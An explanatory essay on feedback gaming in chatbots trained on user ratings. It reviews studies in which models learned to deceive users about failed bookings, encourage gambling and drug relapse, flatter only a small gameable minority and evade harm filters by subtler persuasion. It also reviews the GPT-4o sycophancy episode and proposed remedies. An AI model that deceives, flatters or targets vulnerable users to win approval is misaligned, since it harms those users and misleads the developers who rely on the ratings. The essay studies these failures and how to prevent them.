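Feedback gaming means obtaining good feedback by influencing or deceiving the person who gives it. Training on user feedback can reward flattery and lies because people sometimes approve of responses that don't benefit them. Examples range from praising a bad poem to encouraging someone to start using a drug again.

### Three ways to earn an undeserved reward

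Two other failures also raise the reward without improving the responses, but they don't involve influencing anyone.

| Failure | Why the reward rises | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the reward model | It scores a response higher than users would | Version 12 of Meta's characters, which won on predicted scores but lowered engagement | New comparisons and a retrained reward model |
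| Exploiting the data pipeline | Users' bad reactions never reach the reward | Composer's broken tool calls, which Cursor discarded | Corrected data collection or reward rules |
| Feedback gaming | Users really do give good feedback, because the response flatters or misleads them | An assistant tells a customer that a failed booking went through | Evidence other than the user's reaction |

A developer can often tell which failure has occurred by asking users to rate the response. If they dislike it, the reward model or the pipeline is at fault. If they like it because it misled them, a more accurate reward model makes the problem worse, since it predicts their approval more reliably.

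*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes gaming from feedback tampering, which changes the user more deeply, for example by changing their preferences. The lie about the booking is gaming because the customer still wants the ticket, while the case of the student who came to love finished code is tampering because the student's preferences changed.

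### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested whether feedback gaming would emerge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the responses in each conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per setting, treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but needs only single responses labelled good or bad, not pairs. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

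| Environment | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: the user is struggling with a temptation such as gambling or drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking-assistance: the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
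| Action-advice: the user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time | The user going ahead, because the simulation then gave them a good experience | To play down the risks |
| Political-questions: the user's question reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model mostly behaved well, though some of its advice on risky actions was poor and it tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether it was all right to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid getting caught.

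Most of these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Changing a user's tastes usually increases reward only over a long horizon, but a lie about a booking gets a thumbs-up immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but this was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

The researchers also asked the trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, which they had not done in training. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the user's notes said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user painfully. The model still recommended it, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The reasoning only occasionally stated a plan to exploit users.

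### Two users in a hundred

Realistically, not every user can be won over this way, especially in therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk training with mixed groups. Some users were gameable, meaning that harmful responses could win their approval, while the rest rewarded good advice. Notes in the model's prompt described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still treated the others properly.

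A simple example shows why this increases reward. Suppose a pleased user gives a reward of 1 and a displeased user gives −1. Honest answers please 98 of every 100 users. The other two want flattery, which the 98 dislike.

| Policy | Each of the 98 | Each of the 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 1 | −1 | 0.96 |
| Flatter everyone | −1 | 1 | −0.96 |
| Flatter only the two | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

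Flattering everyone would score badly, so training does not push the model toward a change that most users would notice. Flattering only the two users raises the average reward by 0.04. On a dashboard, this appears as a modest improvement in satisfaction, from 98% to 100%.

The difference is much easier for the training algorithm to detect, because the reward changes by 2 points in those two users' conversations. Selecting extreme ratings makes it easier still. If a developer trains on the worst-rated sixteenth of these 100 conversations, two of the roughly six selected come from the users who wanted flattery, so 2% of users supply about a third of the negative examples.

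In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training data is about the city. By that reasoning, a popular service is more exposed than a small one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

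One critic objected that the researchers had told the model who was gullible. Carroll, replying online as micahcarroll, agreed that the labels were a poor design choice but argued that they had not helped the model learn to manipulate. Safety training makes a model more careful with someone described as gullible, and models learned slightly faster in later experiments without the labels. In one of those experiments, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use red to identify gameable users. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful responses to 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others.

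In those later experiments, however, half of the users were gameable, which makes them much easier to target. With the rewards in the table, flattery increases the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to want it. When half of all users do, any cue that points towards gameability is enough. When 2% do, the cue has to be 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. One phrase in a message will rarely be that informative, but two independent cues, each seven times as common among gameable users, would together be enough. Long conversations and stored memories supply more cues, so they make targeting easier.

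### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues then tested their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test adds remarks such as "I think the answer is…" to quiz questions and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. In another, the model comments on a poem or an argument that the user claims to like or to have written. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model on all of these tests.

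None of these tests includes a struggling user whose notes suggest gullibility, so the model had no cue to respond to. Carroll accepted that the tests were not designed to detect manipulation, but knew of no public test that was. Carroll also conceded that the paper was wrong to call one increase small, because some models' scores on the quiz test rose noticeably when every user was gameable. The claim that standard tests miss the problem is therefore strongest when the harm is targeted.

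A later study found that the tests are also unreliable for predicting which models will learn to exploit users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models in versions of three of the four environments, with half of the users gameable. Models with better scores on a sycophancy test before training exploited users much less in action-advice (rank correlation −0.87), but the scores predicted little in therapy-talk. The models' early behaviour was no better a guide. Three models from one family all began therapy-talk treating gameable and other users alike, but by the end the smallest exploited gameable users more than models smaller than itself did.

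A better test would use conversations like those in the training data, including users' histories, and compare the advice that different users receive for the same problem. Williams and colleagues made this comparison by hand for a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered about taking a little to get through the week. The model told him he needed the drug when the notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, but warned him about relapse when they described him as willing to examine his addiction. Only the developer can run this test thoroughly, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

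### Safety data and filters

To keep the model safe while it learned from users, Williams and colleagues mixed two public safety datasets into every round, using them for as much as 75% of the training data. Harm fell only slightly in some environments and barely changed in therapy-talk. Yet the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores in therapy-talk improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked. One likely reason the harm persisted is that the safety data does not conflict with the user feedback. A model can refuse harmful requests like those in the safety data and still encourage a gambler whose approval it has learned to win.

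The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They gave it a general instruction in one version, a list of principles in another and a five-point scale of harm in a third. A further version used the rejected responses as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably, for two reasons.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter flagged most of the harmful responses, but the model still learned to produce them. Suppose the filter removes every response with a harm score above 2 out of 5. Responses that score 2 may still please gameable users more than those that score 1. Training therefore rewards slightly more encouragement, and the model goes on to give responses that score 4 or 5, although no such response was ever a positive example. By the end of therapy-talk training, the filter was rejecting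 almost every conversation. It would have been more useful if it had checked responses before users saw them.

In booking-assistance, filtering replaced one kind of manipulation with another that is much harder to detect. The filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model stopped making them and learned to talk customers out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let this through, even though its instructions stated that the customer could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A customer who is falsely told that a booking succeeded will eventually find out, but one who is persuaded to stay at home may never suspect anything.

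### Does a larger model resist?

Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harm with the small Llama-3-8B and with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs and colleagues tested size more systematically, with models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that its effect depended on the environment. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk (rank correlation −0.84) but more in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72).

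To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot alone removed the link between model size and harm. The results came close to those for therapy-talk only when gameable users also stopped writing in a validation-seeking style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at telling from a user's tone what they want to hear.

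In therapy-talk, two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size alone did not provide the protection. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training helps because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. Their GRPO training used only five responses per prompt, whereas the KTO setup selects extreme cases from 160 conversations and may pick up rare harmful responses more easily.

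Eleven models is a small sample for such correlations, and five of them came from one family. All the users were again simulated, and a second language model that rated the same responses often disagreed with the first. Current commercial models are also far larger than any in either study. But the results give no reason to assume that greater capability will solve the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

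The best-known case outside the laboratory involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that reached all users on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

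Automated tests before the release raised no alarm, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update.

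By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. Interested users would be able to comment during an optional early-testing phase.

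In this episode, a large developer rewarded thumbs-up in a commercial product and the resulting version passed an A/B test despite a serious fault, but this does not show that the thumbs signal caused the fault. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account is more cautious, saying that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Thumbs data were not entirely new either, since OpenAI already used them in training, according to its first account. Training the same update with and without the added reward would give a much clearer answer, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

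Neither account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users. It flattered users in general, which is probably why people noticed the problem within days. The promised sycophancy tests should catch a similar update, but they might well miss a model that flattered only 2% of users, as the tests in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

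Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate when preference training will make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability $p$ before this stage of training. If training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}$$

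Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. Both averages are over the original model's responses. Agreement becomes more common when the last fraction exceeds 1. If agreeing always scores 0.5 more than correcting and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would rise to only 2.7%. The increase in percentage points is therefore largest where the model was already unsure.

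The average reward can be misleading because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5% are charming enough to score 4. Agreement then scores only 0.2 on average, but training makes it less common with $\beta=2$ and more common with $\beta=1$. A lightly trained model could therefore pass a sycophancy test that a more heavily trained model would fail.

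Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On 30–40% of the questions, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

The researchers also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the response. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a response that agrees with it, whereas an independent annotator may know it is false. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but it applies directly to user feedback, where the same person always writes the message and rates the response.

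*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the conjecture by measuring how much people favour validation in three public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, visitors vote on answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowdworkers acting as users, and Community Alignment contains those of annotators in five countries. The table shows the percentage of the time the preferred response was the more validating one, minus the percentage of the time it was the less validating one.

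| Claims in the user's message | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Low stakes | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it concerns valid claims, where agreeing is the right response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not generally teach models to flatter. But the users voting on their own conversations favoured validation most when the stakes were high or the claim was wrong, as expected under the conjecture. The datasets differ in their questions and participants, and the figures for invalid claims may each come from little more than 100 comparisons.

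Even a weak preference for agreement can change a model's behavior substantially. If people chose agreement over correction 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two responses rewards only 0.2 points apart. With a small KL penalty ($\beta=0.1$), training would multiply the odds of agreeing by more than seven, so a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree about 65% of the time afterward.

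Sycophancy has causes other than human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Before any training as assistants, the models already favoured an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and more so if that person was a professor. They rarely dropped their own answer when a user merely objected, but every later version did so more often, including versions that had only learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Context also matters after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models.

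Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the last fraction in the formula, or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreement always scored 0.5 more, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage. The method needs a program that recognises both the false belief and the agreement. Training could also teach the model to exploit that program's mistakes, for instance by hinting at agreement without stating it.

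### Would real users go along with it?

The strongest objection to Williams and colleagues' experiments is that language models played the users. According to Carroll, the gameable users in therapy-talk would never approve of a response that made them face the truth, so the only way to please them was to encourage the harmful behaviour. The experiments show that training can produce such a strategy despite a model's safety training, but not how many real users are like this. Eshuijs and colleagues' simulated users were less rigid and gave better ratings to responses that asked them questions, though they still marked down caution and refusals.

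Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough. Ratings from real Claude users make such a minority plausible, since conversations with the potential to disempower people received more approval than average. Users rarely rate responses, but a large service would still collect many ratings. If 10 million gameable users each received one response and rated at the same 0.6% rate as Google's developers, they would supply 60,000 ratings. Those ratings would be noisier than simulated ones, though, and most would concern ordinary requests.

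There is little direct evidence from people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), which Williams and colleagues cite, found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In a later post, Carroll and others asked whether that study's evidence was valid. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. But companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, so these cases do not show that the training was the cause.

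Replacing users with paid annotators would reduce the risk. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. But annotators who see only the conversation would miss a failed booking, just as customers do.

Real users punish bad answers, and their feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem with GPT-4o, but it can miss flattery aimed at a small group. If a model flatters 2% of its users, those users are pleased and the other 98% have nothing to complain about. In booking assistance, the booking system's records would expose a lie about a booking, and a developer could catch subtler attempts to steer users by counting how many people who ask for a booking end up with one. An equivalent check for advice about a gambling habit is much harder to find.

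## Rewards aimed at longer-term interests

Judging a response later, when more is known about its effects, could reduce the reward for flattery and lies. Researchers have therefore proposed rewards that account for more of what follows a response, from the next few turns to the user's life months later. Later evidence tends to reflect the user's interests better, but it is harder to collect and harder to link to any one response.

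### Scoring a response by the turns that follow

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. In one response, the assistant writes the code immediately, assuming that the user also wants everything in lower case and common words such as "the" removed. In another, it asks about such choices first. A language model that judges only helpfulness rates the immediate code higher because it looks complete. But the assumptions are wrong, and the final code still fails after the user tries to correct them.

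To find this out during training, a program continues the conversation from each response. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays the user and works towards a hidden goal $g$. The reward for response $m_j$ is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$\text{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{judge}}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)\big]$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures success at the goal, for example whether the final code passes its tests. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's score from 0 to 1 for how interactive the conversation was, and the last term penalises length. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so the simulation covers only the next few turns. Two turns gave a good balance between compute and quality. In the Python example, both responses get a task score of 0 if they are scored immediately, because one has the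 wrong code and the other has none yet. After two simulated turns, the question scores clearly higher.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the untrained model, with and without an instruction to ask questions. These are the results with simulated users for the version trained with DPO on fresh conversations:

| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
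|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: solutions that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative, and the absolute gains over the instructed model are 2 to 4 points. The large gain in interactivity is less impressive than it looks because training rewarded a very similar score.

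The model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate test, it did so on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Cursor's coding model, trained with a different reward, also learned to ask too often.

In a trial, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. About 57% of its users rated their document as very good, compared with 39%. One complained that it asked for information they had already given. The trial required at least eight turns, which suits an assistant that asks questions, and people gave their ratings before anyone had read the documents. It therefore shows that looking ahead can improve satisfaction, but not that users were better off later.

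Rewarding a system over a longer horizon can encourage it to change what users want, as it did with the student who came to prefer finished code. The task score in CollabLLM mostly removes this incentive because the simulated user's goal stays fixed. But real users don't specify their goals in advance, and the man who quarrelled with his sister may not yet know whether he wants to make up with her.

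### Judging once the outcome is known

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wait until the user has acted on the advice before collecting feedback. In their main test, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can learn the specifications only from a chatbot. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K, the customer leaves happy and gives a high rating.

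Let $U(s)$ be the value of the customer's choice when the true state of the world is $s$, including the television's real resolution. A rating on the spot reflects the first quantity below, and a rating after the purchase reflects the second:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b_{\text{user}}}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_{\text{world}}}[U(s)]$$

The customer's belief $b_{\text{user}}$ comes partly from the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic. The chatbot has no such influence over $P_{\text{world}}$, the distribution of actual outcomes. Liang and colleagues simulate those outcomes with a language model whose input excludes the conversation, so the chatbot's claims cannot affect the result.

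Suppose none of the televisions has 8K, so buying one is worth −1 to the customer and buying nothing is worth 0. A customer who believes the chatbot's lie that one has 8K expects a value of 1, so an immediate rating favours lying. A rating after delivery favours honesty, which scores 0 while lying scores −1. If the simulator mistakenly delivered an 8K set one time in five, lying would average −0.6, which is still worse than honesty. The simulator would have to be wrong more than half the time for lying to score higher. Persuasive wording would not help the chatbot with or without these errors, but the errors could still teach it to recommend the wrong products.

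Liang and colleagues trained chatbots in simulation to advise shoppers. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the real value of customers' choices below zero, while training on ratings given with hindsight raised both. They then had 200 people shop with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained in one of these two ways. Participants received a requirement, chose whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

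| Training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after | Real value of the choice | Buyers who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would have missed the difference. The gap after the outcome is large, but the task suits the method unusually well, because participants shopped for features the researchers had assigned them and a single checkable fact determined whether the advice was good.

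Customers who didn't buy a television were given no further information before their hindsight ratings. A chatbot could therefore avoid bad ratings by talking customers out of buying suitable televisions. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did something similar once a filter caught its lies. The chatbot cannot have done this often here, because buying nothing scored 0 and the average score was 0.43. A fuller test would also tell non-buyers what they had missed.

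Hindsight ratings also don't remove all of the chatbot's influence, because if the chatbot has changed a user's preferences, the later rating reflects the changed preferences. A simulation can't show the man whether his sister took their mother's money if it lacks that information. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions whose consequences unfold in several stages.

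### The cost of waiting for real outcomes

Developers can also ask real users what happened. In the man's case, the main options would be:

| Delayed measure | What the developer would find out | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether he finished and sent the letter | Whether sending it was wise |
| Regret | Whether, a month later, he would take the same advice again | Harm he hasn't discovered |
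| Wellbeing scale | How satisfied he is with his life | How much the chatbot had to do with it |
| Retention | Whether he still uses the app | Whether using it does him any good |

Answers like these are scarce, and differences between two versions of a chatbot are likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in regret from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about this many answers for each version:

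$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If the old version's advice led to regret 20% of the time and the new version's 19%, $n$ is about 25,000. With a response rate of 5%, the developer would have to survey 500,000 people per version. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many answers. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations on a wellbeing scale would take about 39,000 answers per version.

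A large service can run such a comparison a few times a year, but training on the answers is much harder. Suppose the man received 600 responses in a month and then answered one question. If each response had a similar, independent effect on his answer, isolating the effect of one would take about 600 times as many observations as it would with a rating that depended on that response alone. Comparing whole versions avoids this problem because all 600 responses come from the version under test and their effects add up. Late measures are therefore better suited to choosing between models than to training on single responses.

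### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

In drug trials, researchers often measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes would take years. An early measure like this is called a surrogate outcome. A chatbot developer might similarly use what people do within a week to predict how they will be doing in six months.

Predicting the late outcome well isn't enough. Let $A$ be the version of the chatbot, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the late outcome. The surrogate gives the right answer if

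$$P(Y\mid S,A)=P(Y\mid S)$$

The assumption is that once we know the early measure $S$, knowing which version someone used doesn't help us predict the late outcome $Y$. This fails if a version affects $Y$ other than through $S$. The relationship between $S$ and $Y$ must also be unchanged since the developer measured it.

Suppose the developer finds that 70% of users who contact an estranged relative within a week are on good terms six months later, compared with 20% of those who don't. With the old version, 40% make contact, so 40% end up on good terms (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%). A new version offers to write the apology, and 60% make contact. Using contact within a week as the surrogate, the developer predicts that 50% will end up on good terms. But relatives can tell that a machine wrote the message, and only 45% of the users who make contact end up on good terms. The true overall figure is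 35%, which is five points lower than with the old version instead of the predicted ten points higher.

Over-optimisation makes this kind of failure more likely, so a surrogate that worked for last year's models may stop working once it becomes the reward. The developer needs to keep following some users for the full six months and recheck the prediction after each major change.

Retention has the same weakness. Even though it is measured later, it shows only whether people still use the product, not whether they benefit from it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two versions can have equal retention and very different value, which violates the condition. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that retention could also rise without benefiting users, since a warmer chatbot left people more inclined to seek AI companionship without improving their wellbeing.

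OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful enough to come back to. It adds that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more for them. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that people who come back have been helped.

### A mode trained for wellbeing

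In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that each provider offer at least one widely available mode that it trains and tests directly for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would have to opt in, and ordinary preference training would remain the default for work such as coding and summarising.

Users would also choose a role for the assistant. For the man, a "concierge" would write the angry letter he asked for, a "collaborator" would think it through with him, and a "coach" might ask how his sister would describe the quarrel. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and he could overrule it. It would watch for patterns such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, point them out and ask whether he wanted a different role.

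Anderson and colleagues describe three sources of reward, from least to most resource-intensive. The first scores each response for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. The second trains a model to use the first part of a conversation to predict how it will turn out. The third collects later outcomes and ranks whole conversations higher if they led to less regret or greater clarity.

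The prediction model can help with credit assignment without becoming the target, through a method called potential-based shaping. If $\Phi(s_t)$ is the predicted outcome at turn $t$, the reward becomes

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma=1$, $\Phi$ is 0 after the outcome is known, and the outcome is 1 if the man and his sister are on good terms after six months and 0 if not. The initial prediction is 0.4. A flattering response raises it to 0.6, for a reward of 0.2. If they remain estranged, the last step gives a reward of −0.6, for a total of −0.4. A franker response might raise the prediction only to 0.5, for a reward of 0.1. If they then make up, the last step adds 0.5, for a total of 0.6. The total is always the real outcome minus the initial prediction, so in principle a faulty predictor cannot change which policy is best. But this requires training on real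 outcomes. If a developer uses the predictions alone, the predictor is another reward model, and training can exploit its mistakes.

People also disagree about what wellbeing is. Anderson and colleagues mention both pleasure and the Aristotelian idea of flourishing through virtuous action without choosing between them, but anyone designing a reward has to choose. Of the two questionnaires they suggest, the Satisfaction with Life Scale measures people's overall judgment of their lives, while the PERMA Profiler has separate scores for things like positive emotion, relationships and meaning. Someone who gives up their evenings to nurse a parent might gain on meaning and lose on positive emotion, so whoever combines the scores has to decide which matters more. Letting users set the goal avoids imposing an answer, but the mode then serves their considered preferences, which is a more modest aim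 than wellbeing.

Measurement can also be intrusive. To learn whether the advice worked, the developer has to ask the man about his family, and his sister never agreed to take part. Anderson and colleagues accept this difficulty and call for follow-ups that are voluntary, minimal and protective of privacy. They point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also affect users' lives, and that nobody audits this. That is fair, but voluntary follow-ups leave out people who would rather not talk about how things went. People who opt into a coaching mode will also differ from those who don't, so a sound test would have to randomly assign volunteers to the new mode or the ordinary one.

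A chatbot could also learn to game a wellbeing reward. It could add "have you thought about how she feels?" to every response, or tell the man how much he has grown just before each weekly survey. His survey answers might improve without any change in his life. Independent evidence would help, but most of what matters in the quarrel leaves no record a developer could properly inspect. Anderson and colleagues suggest keeping truthfulness, support and respect for the user's agency as separate targets, with limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. That would make gaming harder, provided the limits rely on evidence other than the survey.

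Some critics would address the problem through product design instead of training. Anderson and colleagues reply that menus and reminders would keep conflicting with a model trained to win immediate approval. Their paper argues for the mode but does not test it. Trials so far do not show that such training would improve anyone's life.

### Using feedback without maximising it

A more cautious approach is to stop treating user feedback as something to maximise. One version turns it into a constraint. The developer trains for quality $q$, judged in some other way, and requires only that average satisfaction $s$ stay above a floor $c$:

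$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[q]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[s]\ge c$$

Approval above the floor earns nothing extra, but the level of the floor matters. In the earlier example with two gameable users in a hundred, the honest policy had an average reward of 0.96, and the policy that flattered only those two had 1.00. With a floor of 0.95, the honest policy passes and flattery gains nothing, but with a floor of 0.98, only the targeted flattery passes. If a developer keeps raising the floor to match the best version so far, approval gradually becomes a target to maximize again.

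Developers can also use feedback only to diagnose problems. Staff read complaints and conversation logs, work out what went wrong, and correct the training data or the reward themselves. Anthropic's study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted on Willison's AI blog, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Developers can use such figures to decide what to investigate. If the figures aren't used in training, a model cannot raise its reward by changing them.

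*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who said after the GPT-4o episode that any use of thumbs-up data as a reward is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Using the data for diagnosis instead greatly reduces that risk, because a person has to decide that a pattern is a fault before it affects the model. But diagnosis is slow, and staff will miss small improvements that training on millions of reactions would find. They may also miss harm to a small group, which doesn't show up in aggregate figures either.

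The protection disappears if developers also use the same figures to decide which version to release, as OpenAI partly did with the GPT-4o update. To use approval as a diagnosis, developers have to look for the cause of a rise as well as a fall.

### What developers say they aim for

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI gave less weight to time spent and clicks as measures of success than to whether people leave having done what they came for, which is close to task completion. A few months earlier, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it had promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Such weighting should penalize advice that users soon regret, but not advice that keeps them satisfied by misleading them.

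OpenAI's current policy is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announces a version built around five values. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

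Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. Under this guidance, the model should consider how the user might respond to more information or time to think. For instance, it can point out that the user might regret an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

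Hindsight training is compatible with user autonomy as long as the simulated judgment affects only the advice and the user still decides. Regret over an angry email is an easy case because most people would welcome a warning before they sent it. It is harder to advise someone who wants comfort tonight but will want candour tomorrow. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

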